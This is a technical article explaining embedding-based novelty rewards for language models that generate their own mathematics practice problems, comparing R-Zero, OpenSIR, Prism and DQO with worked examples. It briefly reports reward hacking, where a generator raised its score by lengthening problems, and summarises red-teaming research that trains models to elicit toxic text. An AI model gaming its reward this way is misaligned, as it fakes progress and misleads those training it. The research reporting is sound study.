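# Embedding-based novelty rewards for language models that generate their own practice problems

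## What is a problem generator, and why does it return to the same topics?

A problem generator is a language model that writes practice problems to train itself or another language model. The problems are used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. This stage requires many problems with checkable answers, and these problems are slow and expensive for human experts to write. Since 2025, several research groups have let models write them instead. Most of their experiments use mathematics problems, because final answers are easy to compare, and models that are small by current standards, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

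The model that attempts the problems is the solver. Papers call the generator by various names, including teacher, challenger, questioner and proposer. In most designs, the generator receives a numerical reward for problems of suitable difficulty, and with that reward it tends to keep returning to a few familiar topics. Researchers call this diversity collapse or curriculum collapse, though topic collapse is the plainest name.

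One remedy for repeated topics is a novelty reward, a bonus that grows the more a problem differs from earlier ones. To measure the difference, a separate model turns each problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meaning. Whether this bonus is useful depends on the details of the training loop and on how a difficulty reward alone affects the mix of topics.

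### One round of training

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of the loop that several later systems copied. People supply only a prompt, with no problem set or answers. Two copies of the same base model are used, one as the generator and the other as the solver.

Each round begins by training the generator. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a brand-new competition problem from any field of mathematics, hard enough that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve it. The prompt lists algebra, geometry, number theory, combinatorics, probability and several other fields, so it already asks for variety. The solver, which stays frozen in this phase, then writes ten answers to each problem. No correct answer is provided, so the most common of the ten becomes the reference answer. The solve rate is the share of attempts that match it. For example,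 if six of the ten attempts end in 42, the reference answer is 42 and the solve rate is 0.6. The generator's reward depends on this rate and peaks at 0.5. After five training steps, the roles switch.

The generator stays frozen and writes 8,000 candidate problems. The solver again answers each one ten times, and a problem enters the training set only if between three and seven of the answers match. This filter removes problems that are too easy or too hard. It also removes many that make no sense, because an ambiguous question tends to produce many different answers. The solver trains on the remaining problems for fifteen steps and receives a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the reference and 0 for any other. The next round begins with the improved solver.

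The majority vote can be wrong. Huang and colleagues compared the voted answers with those of GPT-4o, a stronger model, and found that 79% matched after the first round and 63% after the third. The solve rate therefore measures how often the solver's answers agree with each other, so a problem looks easy if the solver gives the same wrong answer every time.

Both roles learn by Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each output against others sampled from the same prompt. For the generator the outputs are problems. Each output *i* in a group, with reward *r*, receives an advantage

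$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma},$$

where *m* is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

R-Zero's reward for difficulty is proportional to min(*s*, 1 − *s*), where *s* is the solve rate. Ignoring the constant factor, four problems with solve rates of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 earn 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.11) gives advantages of roughly 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. To keep updates from going too far, clipping limits how much one update can gain by changing the probability of any single token (a word or piece of a word), and a penalty grows as the model drifts from an earlier version of itself.

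The formula also explains the preference for a solve rate of one half. If all of the solver's answers to a problem earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from that problem. Rewards vary most when half the answers are correct and half are incorrect. Huang and colleagues add a theoretical reason. The distance between the current solver and the best possible one has a lower bound proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the solve rate, and this bound is largest at *s* = 0.5.

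Training the generator this way helps the solver. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was 42.6 before any training. It rose to 45.0 after training on problems from an untrained generator, and to 49.9 with problems from a trained one. The gain from training the generator was much smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family, which averaged 52.1 with the untrained generator and 53.7 with the trained one.

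### Why a reward for difficulty narrows the topics

The reward min(*s*, 1 − *s*) does not depend on topic, so a geometry problem and a counting problem with the same solve rate earn the same reward. Similar systems use the same kind of reward. In Absolute Zero (2025), the generator earns one minus the solve rate, or nothing if every attempt fails, according to a comparison of designs in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025). Training on min(*s*, 1 − *s*) can still change the mix of topics, because some topics produce solve rates slightly closer to one half than others do, and reinforcement learning turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

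How large follows from the usual objective for this kind of training. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the trained generator writes problem *y*, let π₀(*y*) be that probability before training, and let *R*(*y*) be the reward. The best π is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over problems drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β controls how strongly the term penalizes π for moving away from π₀.

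*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the solution in a few lines. Set the derivative with respect to π(*y*) to zero, with a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one:

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for π(*y*) gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

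If the problems within a topic all earn about the same reward, the topic's final probability is also proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose two topics start out equally likely, and the solver's average solve rates on them are 0.45 and 0.40, which are also their rewards. With β = 0.01, the penalty coefficient in R-Zero, the first topic becomes exp(0.05/0.01) = e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the second. The second topic nearly disappears because of a difference in solve rate too small to detect in ten attempts at a single problem. Raising β to 0.1 reduces the ratio to 1.6 to 1, but the stronger penalty also keeps the generator close to its starting behavior in every other respect, including the difficulty of its problems.

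A bonus of 0.05 for the second topic makes the two rewards equal, so the topics become equally likely. A bonus of 0.10 would make the second topic 148 times as likely as the first. Because a small change in the bonus has such a large effect, no fixed bonus per topic is safe. A bonus that shrinks as the generator writes more problems on a topic works better. A novelty reward should behave this way, because it compares each problem with those already written.

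The starting probabilities also matter. Two topics with equal rewards keep their initial ratio, so a subject that the base model rarely writes about stays rare unless its problems earn more than the others. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make this point more generally in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With a weak penalty, or with several outcomes that earn equal rewards, the target distribution is itself concentrated, whichever of the two common directions of the KL term is used. Better exploration would only bring the model closer to that narrow target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the same collapse to maximising expected reward, which gives no credit for preserving several good outcomes.

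Real training differs from this calculation in several ways, some with opposing effects. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO's optimum differs from the formula above because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group. In a group of two, the better output always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether the gap in reward is 0.05 or 0.5. Small differences in reward between topics can therefore affect training as much as large ones. Vojnovic and Yun also conclude that at β = 0.04, a common default in early 2025, the outcome may depend mostly on the reward and very little on the starting model.

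On the other hand, a run can stop well short of any optimum; R-Zero's generator takes only five steps a round. The rewards also change, because once the solver has trained on a topic, its solve rate there should rise above one half and the topic then earns the generator less reward. That ought to push the generator to other topics. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-Diverse* that this leads to cycling, because a generator whose reward ignores earlier rounds can drift back to topics it has already used. The figure of 148 to 1 is therefore best read as indicating the direction of the pressure and, roughly, its strength.

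Yu and colleagues give a less formal explanation that fits the role of π₀. Self-play adds no outside knowledge, so a model tends to set itself problems in areas it already knows well. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) contrasts problem generation with games such as Go, where fixed rules define legal moves and wins. No such rules constrain a written problem, and the generator can earn its reward without understanding why the problem is hard.

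### R-Zero's penalty on shared wording

Huang and colleagues did not rely on difficulty alone. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for repetition, which works on the batch of problems that the generator has just written. For each pair of problems in the batch, the program computes BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short runs of words two texts have in common, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. One minus BLEU serves as the distance between the two problems. A clustering algorithm then merges problems into groups as long as the average distance between them stays below 0.5. The penalty for a problem is the size of its cluster |*C*| divided by the size of the batch *B*, and the whole reward is

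$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|s - \tfrac12\right| - \frac{|C|}{B}\right).$$

A problem that breaks the required format gets zero. In a batch of 128, a problem without close neighbours loses 1/128, which is less than 0.01, while a problem in a cluster of 32 loses 0.25.

The difficulty term in this formula is twice min(*s*, 1 − *s*), the form in which Li and colleagues restate it. The factor of two has no effect in GRPO when difficulty is the only term, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels it. When the reward also includes a penalty, the factor doubles the weight of difficulty relative to that penalty.

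A penalty of this shape could in principle be strong enough, provided the clusters follow topics. On the published scale, the two topics in the earlier example earn rewards of 0.90 and 0.80, and without a penalty the ratio between their shares is e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1. If each topic formed exactly one cluster, the penalty would equal the topic's share of the batch. The favoured topic would then lose reward as it spread, and by the same formula the two would settle at about 55% and 45%. If instead each problem were worded differently enough to form its own cluster, every problem would lose the same 1/128, the gap in reward would stay at 0.10, and the ratio would return to 22,000 to 1.

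BLEU clusters problems by shared wording, so it can miss repeats that use the same method in a new story. For example, one problem might ask how long two trains take to meet if they start 300 kilometres apart and approach each other at 60 and 90 kilometres an hour. Another might ask how long two pumps take to fill a 300-litre tank at 60 and 90 litres an hour. Both are solved by dividing 300 by 150, which gives two hours, but they share few runs of words, so BLEU places them far apart. A threshold of 0.5 is also lenient, because only near copies reach it. R-Zero's program splits the text on spaces alone, without removing punctuation or capitals, so "tank" and "tank," count as different words.

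Li and colleagues name this as one of two flaws in the penalty. The other is that the penalty compares problems only within the current batch, so a generator can write the same batch again later without a larger penalty. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) also reports that penalties on shared wording fail to prevent collapse.

The penalty still helps. When Huang and colleagues removed it from the training of Qwen3-4B-Base, the mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 45.8 and the average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 28.7. Near-copies evidently hurt the solver's training, and a crude filter catches them. They reported only accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how many topics the generator covered with or without the penalty. *Learning What to Practice* (September 2026) reuses R-Zero's clusters and penalty unchanged.

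### What happened to the problems during training

Yu and colleagues reran R-Zero as a baseline for R-Few, their own system, which shows the generator a few human-written examples. During training, they tracked the diversity of the generated problems with a measure based on the number of different two-word sequences. It fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. R-Zero's reward included a repetition penalty throughout, so the penalty failed to keep even the wording varied, although wording is the only thing it acts on directly.

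After step 50 the measure rose again, but this doesn't by itself show that the generator had recovered. The problems also grew much longer over the same period, and a longer text contains more different word pairs whatever it is about. Yu and colleagues attribute the rise mostly to length. They also treat the length as a form of reward hacking, meaning that the generator raised its score through a surface feature that nobody intended to reward. The share of problems that a fixed model got wrong also went up during training, but Yu and colleagues think R-Zero's problems became harder mainly because they became longer.

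The early fall is the firmer of the two findings, because greater length would have raised the measure. It shows that vocabulary and phrasing became less varied. A narrower range of topics is a likely cause, but a generator that came to use one fixed phrasing for every subject would produce the same curve.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) reports a contrary result from a simpler version of the loop, using models of about 3 billion parameters. The prompt names a single narrow topic, such as three-digit arithmetic, and the generator receives a reward of 1 unless the solver's answers all agree or all differ. The paper compares problems written one at a time during training with 6,400 that the model wrote beforehand, sixteen per request, under instructions to range from easy to hard. The problems written during training looked clearly more varied on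 a two-dimensional plot, and the solver learned more from them. The generator started with problems like 563 + 247 − 189, and by step 20 it was combining division, powers and brackets.

So a reward for difficulty can widen the range of problems for a while, at least compared with asking for variety in a prompt. The setting differs from R-Zero's in ways that reduce the conflict between difficulty and variety. The topic is fixed in advance, so problems can vary only in form and difficulty, and a harder arithmetic problem nearly always looks different from an easier one. The comparison also involves a batch of problems written all at once, and Chen and colleagues give no figure for how the variety of problems changed from the first step to the last.

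### From wording to meaning

Two-word sequences and BLEU both count words, and the train and pump problems show how little words may reveal. Embeddings are an attempt to compare meanings instead. An encoder, a separate model that stays frozen while the others train, reads a text and returns its embedding. The usual comparison between two embeddings **a** and **b** is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

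$$\cos(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=\frac{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b}{\|\mathbf a\|\,\|\mathbf b\|}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but three are enough for an example. Suppose an encoder assigns (0.8, 0.6, 0) to the problem about two trains, (0.6, 0.8, 0) to one about two cyclists riding towards each other, and (0, 0.6, 0.8) to one about seating five guests in a row. Each vector has length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the trains and the cyclists, the cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. The cosine is 0.36 for the trains and the guests, a distance of 0.64, and 0.48 for the cyclists and the guests, a distance of 0.52. The mean of the three distances,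 0.40, can measure how varied the set is. It is harder to predict whether an encoder would also place the pump problem near the train problem, since the two share a method but hardly any subject matter.

Measures of this kind can give very different results from word counts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the openly released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model across post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. Their semantic measure, the mean cosine distance between the embeddings of the 16 answers, fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the version that reasons at length before it answers and 0.11 in the version that answers directly.

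Their lexical measure held steady or rose. It counts distinct word sequences relative to the number expected from random draws, which removes much of the advantage longer texts have in a raw count. The gap between the lexical and semantic measures was widest in story writing, where the reasoning model's lexical score went from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic score dropped from 0.54 to 0.20, so the trained model's stories varied more in wording but less in meaning.

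This is good evidence that a lexical measure can miss a loss of variety in meaning, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning does, because nearly all of the reasoning model's loss came at supervised fine-tuning. In that stage a model imitates example answers, here written by two other models. It removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity on average, and the later reinforcement learning restored about 4 points. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Some tasks were exceptions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the original diversity from the model that answers directly, and Karouzos and colleagues think the reward had concentrated that model on one dominant way of solving the problems.

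The study also measured only answers, not generated problems. The two cases are similar in that R-Zero's generator responds repeatedly to one fixed prompt, much as these models gave 16 answers to each of theirs. But unlike 16 new problems, 16 correct answers to a school arithmetic question should resemble one another.

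## How is novelty computed from embeddings?

The mean cosine distance measures how varied a whole set of texts is, but a reward needs a separate score for each new problem, because GRPO cancels any bonus that a whole group shares. The designer of a novelty reward therefore has to choose which earlier problems to compare a new one with, and how to turn the distances into a single number. Researchers have used four main rules, which can rank the same two problems in opposite orders.

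### Novelty search and the first cosine bonus

The idea of rewarding novelty comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program produces successive generations of candidate solutions and keeps the best-scoring ones as parents. The score normally measures progress towards a goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) dropped the goal and selected candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones, a method they called novelty search. In one task, a simulated robot had to get through a maze with dead ends close to the exit. Scoring robots by their closeness to the exit favours those that get stuck in these dead ends, while novelty search rewards any robot that ends up somewhere new. In another task, robots had to walk on two legs. The first robots fall over, and those that fall in a new way are rewarded. Once the easy ways of falling run out, a robot has to stay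 upright for a while to do anything new. Novelty search did better than selecting for the goal on both tasks.

Lehman and Stanley measured the novelty of a behaviour *x* by its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where μᵢ is the *i*-th nearest behaviour. The neighbours come from the current generation and from an archive, a permanent store of past behaviours. A behaviour enters the archive only if its own novelty exceeds a threshold.

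They expected the search to stay manageable because many different controllers produce the same behaviour. If a robot is described by its final position in the maze, all the controllers that reach that position count as one. With written problems, the encoder has to do this merging, and it may not place the train and pump problems together. Physics also limits what a robot can do, while a text can vary in endless ways that have nothing to do with mathematics.

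Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to language models. They trained a small model to write prompts that make another model produce toxic text. This kind of deliberate search for failures is known as red teaming. A model trained only for success at it settles on a few prompts that work, much as a problem generator settles on a few topics. Hong and colleagues added a bonus for low similarity to earlier prompts:

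$$B(x)=-\sum_{x'\in\mathcal X}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big).$$

Here φ(*x*) is the embedding of prompt *x*, and the set 𝒳 contains every prompt written so far in training. Two more bonuses rewarded low word overlap and randomness.

When the task was to continue film reviews, prompts from models trained with these bonuses drew about as many toxic responses as prompts from models trained without them, and they varied more in wording and embeddings. Hong and colleagues also tried raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. Even a temperature of 2.0 produced less variety than the bonuses did at 0.7. A higher temperature makes the next prompt harder to predict, but it doesn't reward the model for avoiding prompts it has already written.

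A sum like this one grows with the history, but Hong and colleagues treat the bonus as having the same bounded scale as their toxicity reward, and *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an average. Later work on problem generators also uses the average.

### Distance to the nearest earlier problem

In *OpenSIR* (2025), Kwan, Leang and colleagues train a single model as both generator and solver. The problem pool starts with one entry, "What is 1+1?", and every valid problem joins it at the end of each round. The novelty score of a new problem *q* is its cosine distance from the nearest problem in the pool *P*:

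$$\text{score}(q)=\min_{q'\in P}\big(1-\cos(\mathbf e_q,\mathbf e_{q'})\big).$$

A single close match is enough to remove nearly all of this score, so the rule is well suited to catching repeats.

To compare this rule with the others, suppose embeddings have only two entries and length 1, so a single angle specifies each problem's embedding. The pool holds three algebra problems, at 0°, 10° and 20°, and one geometry problem at 90°. The generator writes two candidates. One is at 55°, halfway between the geometry problem and the nearest algebra problem. The other is at 95° and is almost a copy of the geometry problem.

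The candidate at 55° is 35° from its nearest neighbours, so it scores 1 − cos 35° = 0.181. The near-copy is 5° from the geometry problem, so it scores 1 − cos 5° = 0.004. The new problem's score is nearly 50 times the near-copy's.

This score has a weakness because it depends only on the nearest neighbour. A candidate at 125° would score 0.181, the same as the candidate at 55°, because each is 35° from its nearest neighbour, even though the candidate at 125° is much farther from the three algebra problems. Li and colleagues object that a problem can differ from each earlier problem individually and still belong to a region that the generator has covered many times.

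OpenSIR also misses repetition within a round, because its pool contains only problems from earlier rounds. If the generator wrote the 55° problem twenty times in one round, each copy would be eligible for the full 0.181 bonus. The bonus would cancel out if the copies filled an entire GRPO group, but not if they were scattered over several groups. Novelty search avoids this by counting the current generation among the neighbours.

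The distance from a candidate to its nearest stored problem also shrinks as the pool fills. If the pool held a problem at every 10° from 0° to 90°, every candidate in that range would be within 5° of one, and the highest possible score there would be 0.004 instead of 0.181. A difficulty reward would stay on the same scale, so novelty would gradually lose influence on the total reward.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with this by rescaling the scores in each batch. If a batch has mean score μ and standard deviation *s*, an output with score *r* receives

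$$R=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-5\,\dfrac{r-\mu}{s+0.1}\right)}.$$

An average output gets 0.5. An output one standard deviation above the mean gets 0.92 when *s* is 0.1, but only 0.61 when *s* is 0.01, because the constant 0.1 in the denominator limits how much the formula magnifies tiny differences. The drawback is that the reward now measures only how an output compares with the rest of its batch, so a batch of near-copies receives about the same average reward as a batch of new problems.

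### Average similarity to the pool

The score can also use every problem in the pool:

$$\text{score}(q)=1-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{q'\in P}\cos(\mathbf e_q,\mathbf e_{q'}).$$

The purpose is to push the generator away from crowded regions. This rule separates the two candidates that tied under the nearest-distance rule: the one at 125° scores 1.11 and the one at 55° scores 0.27. (The score can exceed 1 because cosines are negative beyond 90°.)

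Averaging fails on the near-copy, however. The new problem, at 55°, has cosines of 0.57, 0.71, 0.82 and 0.82 with the four pool problems, which average 0.73. The near-copy, at 95°, has cosines of −0.09, 0.09, 0.26 and 1.00, which average 0.31. Subtracting each average from 1 gives scores of 0.27 for the new problem and 0.69 for the near-copy. The near-copy scores about two and a half times as high because its distance from three algebra problems outweighs its closeness to one geometry problem.

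The reason is simple algebra. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine equals the dot product of the new embedding with the average of the stored embeddings:

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{q'\in P}\mathbf e_q\cdot\mathbf e_{q'}=\mathbf e_q\cdot\bar{\mathbf e}.$$

The pool affects the score only through a single vector. In the example, that vector has length 0.82 and points to 27°. A candidate scores better the farther it is from 27°, even if the pool already contains a problem in the same place.

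Repeating the near-copy lowers its score only slowly. In the four-problem pool, the 95° problem outscores the 55° one until the pool holds eight copies of the 95° problem. In a pool of 4,000 problems with the same proportions, losing that lead takes more than 7,000 copies. Zhao and colleagues identified this flaw in the red-teaming bonus. As the history grows, each new prompt changes the average less, so the model can keep repeating an outlier. They point out that the word-overlap bonus doesn't have this flaw, because BLEU compares each word sequence with its best match among all the earlier texts. One exact copy in the history produces a high overlap, however many other texts there are.

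They fix this by averaging over only the *k* nearest neighbours, as in novelty search. The near-copy can still score higher at first. With *k* = 2, the 55° problem scores 0.18, since both of its nearest neighbours are 35° away, while the near-copy scores 0.37, the average of 0.004 for the geometry problem and 0.74 for the algebra problem at 20°. Once one copy is in the pool, though, the next has neighbours at distances of 0 and 0.004 and scores 0.002. The number of times a repeat can get a large bonus therefore depends on *k* rather than on the size of the pool. This makes the average over the nearest few neighbours a better basis for a reward than the full average, although *k* has to be small compared with the number of problems in a well-covered topic.

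Averaging over the whole pool can still be useful when paired with a rule that catches copies, so Li and colleagues combine it with a penalty on the single closest match.

### Rarity of the problem's cluster

Another approach is to sort problems into fixed groups and count how often the generator produces a problem in each one. Prism, the system in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, does this. Before training, its encoder turns about 12,500 human-written competition problems from the MATH dataset into embeddings with 1,024 entries. The *k*-means algorithm then divides the embeddings into 128 clusters by repeatedly assigning each embedding to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its embeddings. The final centres, or centroids, stay fixed throughout training.

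Each new problem joins the cluster with the most similar centroid. If *n*_c is the running count for that cluster and *n̄* is the mean count over all 128, the rarity score is

$$d(q)=\exp\left(-\frac{n_c}{\bar n}\right).$$

A problem scores 1 if its cluster has a count of zero, 0.37 if the count is average, and 0.14 if it is twice the average. Unlike nearest distances, these scores stay the same if training goes on longer and every count doubles, because each count is divided by the average, *n̄*.

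If the centroids lie in the plane at 10° for algebra and 90° for geometry, the boundary between the clusters is at 50°, so both candidates count as geometry. The pool has three algebra problems and one geometry problem, a mean of 2 per cluster. A geometry problem scores exp(−1/2) = 0.61 and an algebra problem scores exp(−3/2) = 0.22. The rule favours the less-visited topic, as a reward for topic coverage should, but it gives the same 0.61 to the new problem at 55° and the near-copy at 95°.

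| Rule | New problem at 55° | Near-copy at 95° |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest pool problem | 0.181 | 0.004 |
| One minus average similarity | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Rarity of the cluster | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The numbers in different rows have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

Fixed clusters have other problems. Near a boundary, a small change in wording can change the score a lot. For example, moving a problem from 49° to 51° would raise its score from 0.22 to 0.61. A kind of problem missing from MATH has no cluster of its own, so it joins the closest one. A problem earns nothing extra for combining two topics. The clusters are also broad, with nearly 100 MATH problems in each on average, and the score doesn't measure variety within them. Cluster rarity therefore directly rewards an even spread over topics but is a poor way to prevent repeats.

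Unlike OpenSIR's rule, Prism also relies on human-written problems from MATH to determine which differences count as a change of topic, though the generator never trains on them.

### The determinant of a group's similarity matrix

A determinant measures how varied a group of outputs is as a whole, whereas the rules so far score each problem against an existing pool or set of counts. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a determinant in its method, DQO, to measure the variety among several answers to the same prompt. The calculation would be the same for a group of problems.

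The method embeds *k* outputs as vectors of length 1 and puts the cosine of every pair into a *k* × *k* matrix *L*. The determinant of *L* is the square of the volume that the vectors span. Vectors that point in clearly different directions span a large volume, while near-copies span almost none. For two vectors at an angle θ,

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&\cos\theta\\ \cos\theta&1\end{pmatrix}=1-\cos^2\theta=\sin^2\theta.$$

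Two vectors 5° apart give 0.0076, and two vectors 90° apart give 1.

In this form, one exact duplicate makes the determinant zero, however varied the rest of the group is. DQO adds the logarithm of the determinant to the training objective, and the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the determinant approaches zero. To avoid this, DQO uses log det(*L* + *I*), where *I* is the identity matrix. The result always lies between 0 and *k*. For the pair 5° apart, the logarithm changes from −4.88 to 1.10, and for the pair at right angles it changes from 0 to 1.39. This makes the scores stable but the penalty for copying much milder, since the gap between a near-copy and a fully different pair shrinks from 4.88 to 0.29.

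Chen and colleagues reject a simpler measure, the average distance between all pairs in the group, because it can be high when the outputs form a few tight clusters that are far apart. Suppose all problems on a topic have the same embedding, the embeddings of topics A and B are at right angles, and topic C has a cosine of 0.6 with each of them. A group with two A problems and two B problems has an average distance of 0.67. Replacing one B problem with a C problem adds a third topic but lowers the average to 0.53, because C lies between the other two. The same change raises the determinant of *L* + *I* from 9 to 9.48. When Chen and colleagues had a model recommend cities, the average-distance version settled mostly on two of them.

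Because the determinant is a single number for the whole group, it would drop out of GRPO if every member received it. DQO instead credits each output with what it adds to the group. For output *i*, the credit is

$$\log\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)},$$

where *L*₋ᵢ is the similarity matrix without that output. In the group with two A problems, one B and one C, the B problem earns 0.59, the C problem 0.46 and each A problem 0.37. The duplicates earn the least, and B earns more than C because it lies farther from A. Chen and colleagues adopted this form mainly to reduce the noise in training updates, which grows with the size of the group when every output carries the credit for all of them.

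The determinant doesn't compare a group with earlier rounds, so a generator could write the same well-spread group in every round and receive the same reward each time. The determinant of *L* is also zero whenever a group has more vectors than each embedding has entries. For example, any three vectors in a plane give zero, because a plane has only two independent directions. This limit hardly matters when embeddings have a thousand entries and groups are small.

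### Batch, history and fading counts

The number of past rounds included in the comparison can matter as much as the formula. Suppose a generator writes varied algebra problems in its first round, varied geometry problems in its second, and the same algebra problems again in its third. A rule that compares problems only within the current round gives the first and third rounds the same score.

Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's batch-only penalty fell during training while new problems became more similar to those from earlier rounds. In both R-Zero and *Learning What to Practice*, the penalty applies only to the problems used to train the generator, so it can change the problems the solver gets only by changing the generator.

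A comparison within one group makes more sense for answers. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) rewards varied solutions to the same problem, so comparing them with solutions to other problems would be of little use. The method uses a majority vote to split the answers into those that agree with the majority and those that don't. An answer's novelty score is 1 minus the average of two numbers. The first is its average similarity to the other answers in its set, and the second is its highest similarity to any other answer in the whole group. The method then rescales the scores in each set to run from 0 to 1, so the most unusual answer in a set gets the top novelty score even if all the answers there are nearly identical.

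*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) extends the comparison to recently generated problems. This catches a repeat that soon follows the original, but a topic can return without penalty once its earlier problems are no longer recent.

OpenSIR's pool keeps every valid problem from earlier rounds, so the returning algebra problems in the example would score close to zero. However, comparing new problems with the full history can also give low scores to useful ones. An old topic may become useful again because the solver has forgotten it or is ready for harder versions, and a harder version may still have an embedding close to the original. Li and colleagues also compare new problems with earlier rounds, but they address forgetting separately by aiming for stored problems from those rounds to make up 30% of the solver's training set.

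The novelty reward also depends on which problems are stored. Li and colleagues keep only problems whose solve rate was suitable for training the solver. They don't store a problem that was too hard, so the generator can write it again without a similarity penalty, though its difficulty reward will probably be low again. OpenSIR has a looser rule for storing problems and leaves out fewer of them.

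Prism uses a count that fades. After each batch, the count for cluster *k* changes to

$$n_k\leftarrow 0.99\,n_k+0.01\,m_k,$$

where *m*_k is the number of problems from that batch in the cluster. The counts carry over from one round to the next. Each batch loses 1% of its influence with every batch that follows, and half of it after 69 batches. This is meant to let a cluster that was popular early in training become rare again, so that the generator has a reason to return to it.

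In the published experiments, Prism's generator trained for only 24 steps, six in each of four rounds. By the last update, the first batch still had about 79% of its original weight, so the fading count behaved almost like a full history. The results therefore can't show whether letting old topics return is helpful. Testing that would take a longer run or a faster decay.

### Computing cost

Comparing embeddings takes little time relative to the rest of the training loop. In each round, OpenSIR compares every new problem with every problem in the pool. Kwan and colleagues report that these comparisons take under 3 seconds per iteration. The encoder runs while the solver is writing its answers, so it adds almost no waiting time.

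The computation and memory needed grow with the pool, but slowly enough to be manageable. Comparing 128 new problems with 100,000 stored ones, at 1,024 entries per embedding, takes about 13 billion multiplications, which is a small job for a modern graphics processor. Storing the 100,000 embeddings takes about 400 megabytes at standard precision.

Prism makes only 128 comparisons per problem, however long training has run. On a machine with eight H100 processors, embedding the problems and assigning them to clusters added 2.4 minutes (1.7%) to a round that otherwise took 145 minutes, 82 of which were spent training the solver. Computing the determinant also takes little compute when the groups are small, because the matrix has one row and one column per output.

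The computation required is therefore a weak reason to prefer one rule over another, or to limit the comparison to a single batch. The choice of encoder is a larger uncertainty, because it determines every distance and every cluster. Neither OpenSIR nor Prism was tested with a second encoder. Kwan and colleagues cite OpenSIR's gains on four base models as evidence that the approach is robust, but those experiments varied the model that writes and solves the problems, not the encoder.

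## How is novelty weighed against difficulty and validity?

An encoder returns an embedding for any text, even text that makes no sense as a problem. The embedding of a jumble of mathematical terms can be far from those of all earlier problems, so a generator rewarded only for novelty could score higher by writing nonsense than by writing a sound problem on a new topic. The reward must therefore also depend on a condition that nonsense rarely meets.

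Many invalid problems look normal. Kwan and colleagues checked samples of OpenSIR's problems by hand and found that more than half were invalid at the start of training, often because they left out necessary information. One problem was to find the difference in growth between two investments with continuous interest after five years, but it gave neither interest rate. An embedding is unlikely to reveal this omission, because the problem has the same subject and vocabulary as valid problems about interest.

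The usual check is the solve rate, which has to measure both difficulty and validity. The interest problem had a solve rate of 0.125 over eight attempts, so no two answers matched. A valid but very hard problem can produce the same result, so excluding problems with low solve rates also excludes some good ones.

### Adding the rewards

OpenSIR adds four scores for each problem:

$$r = \text{solvability} + \text{length} + \text{distance} + 0.1\times\text{format}.$$

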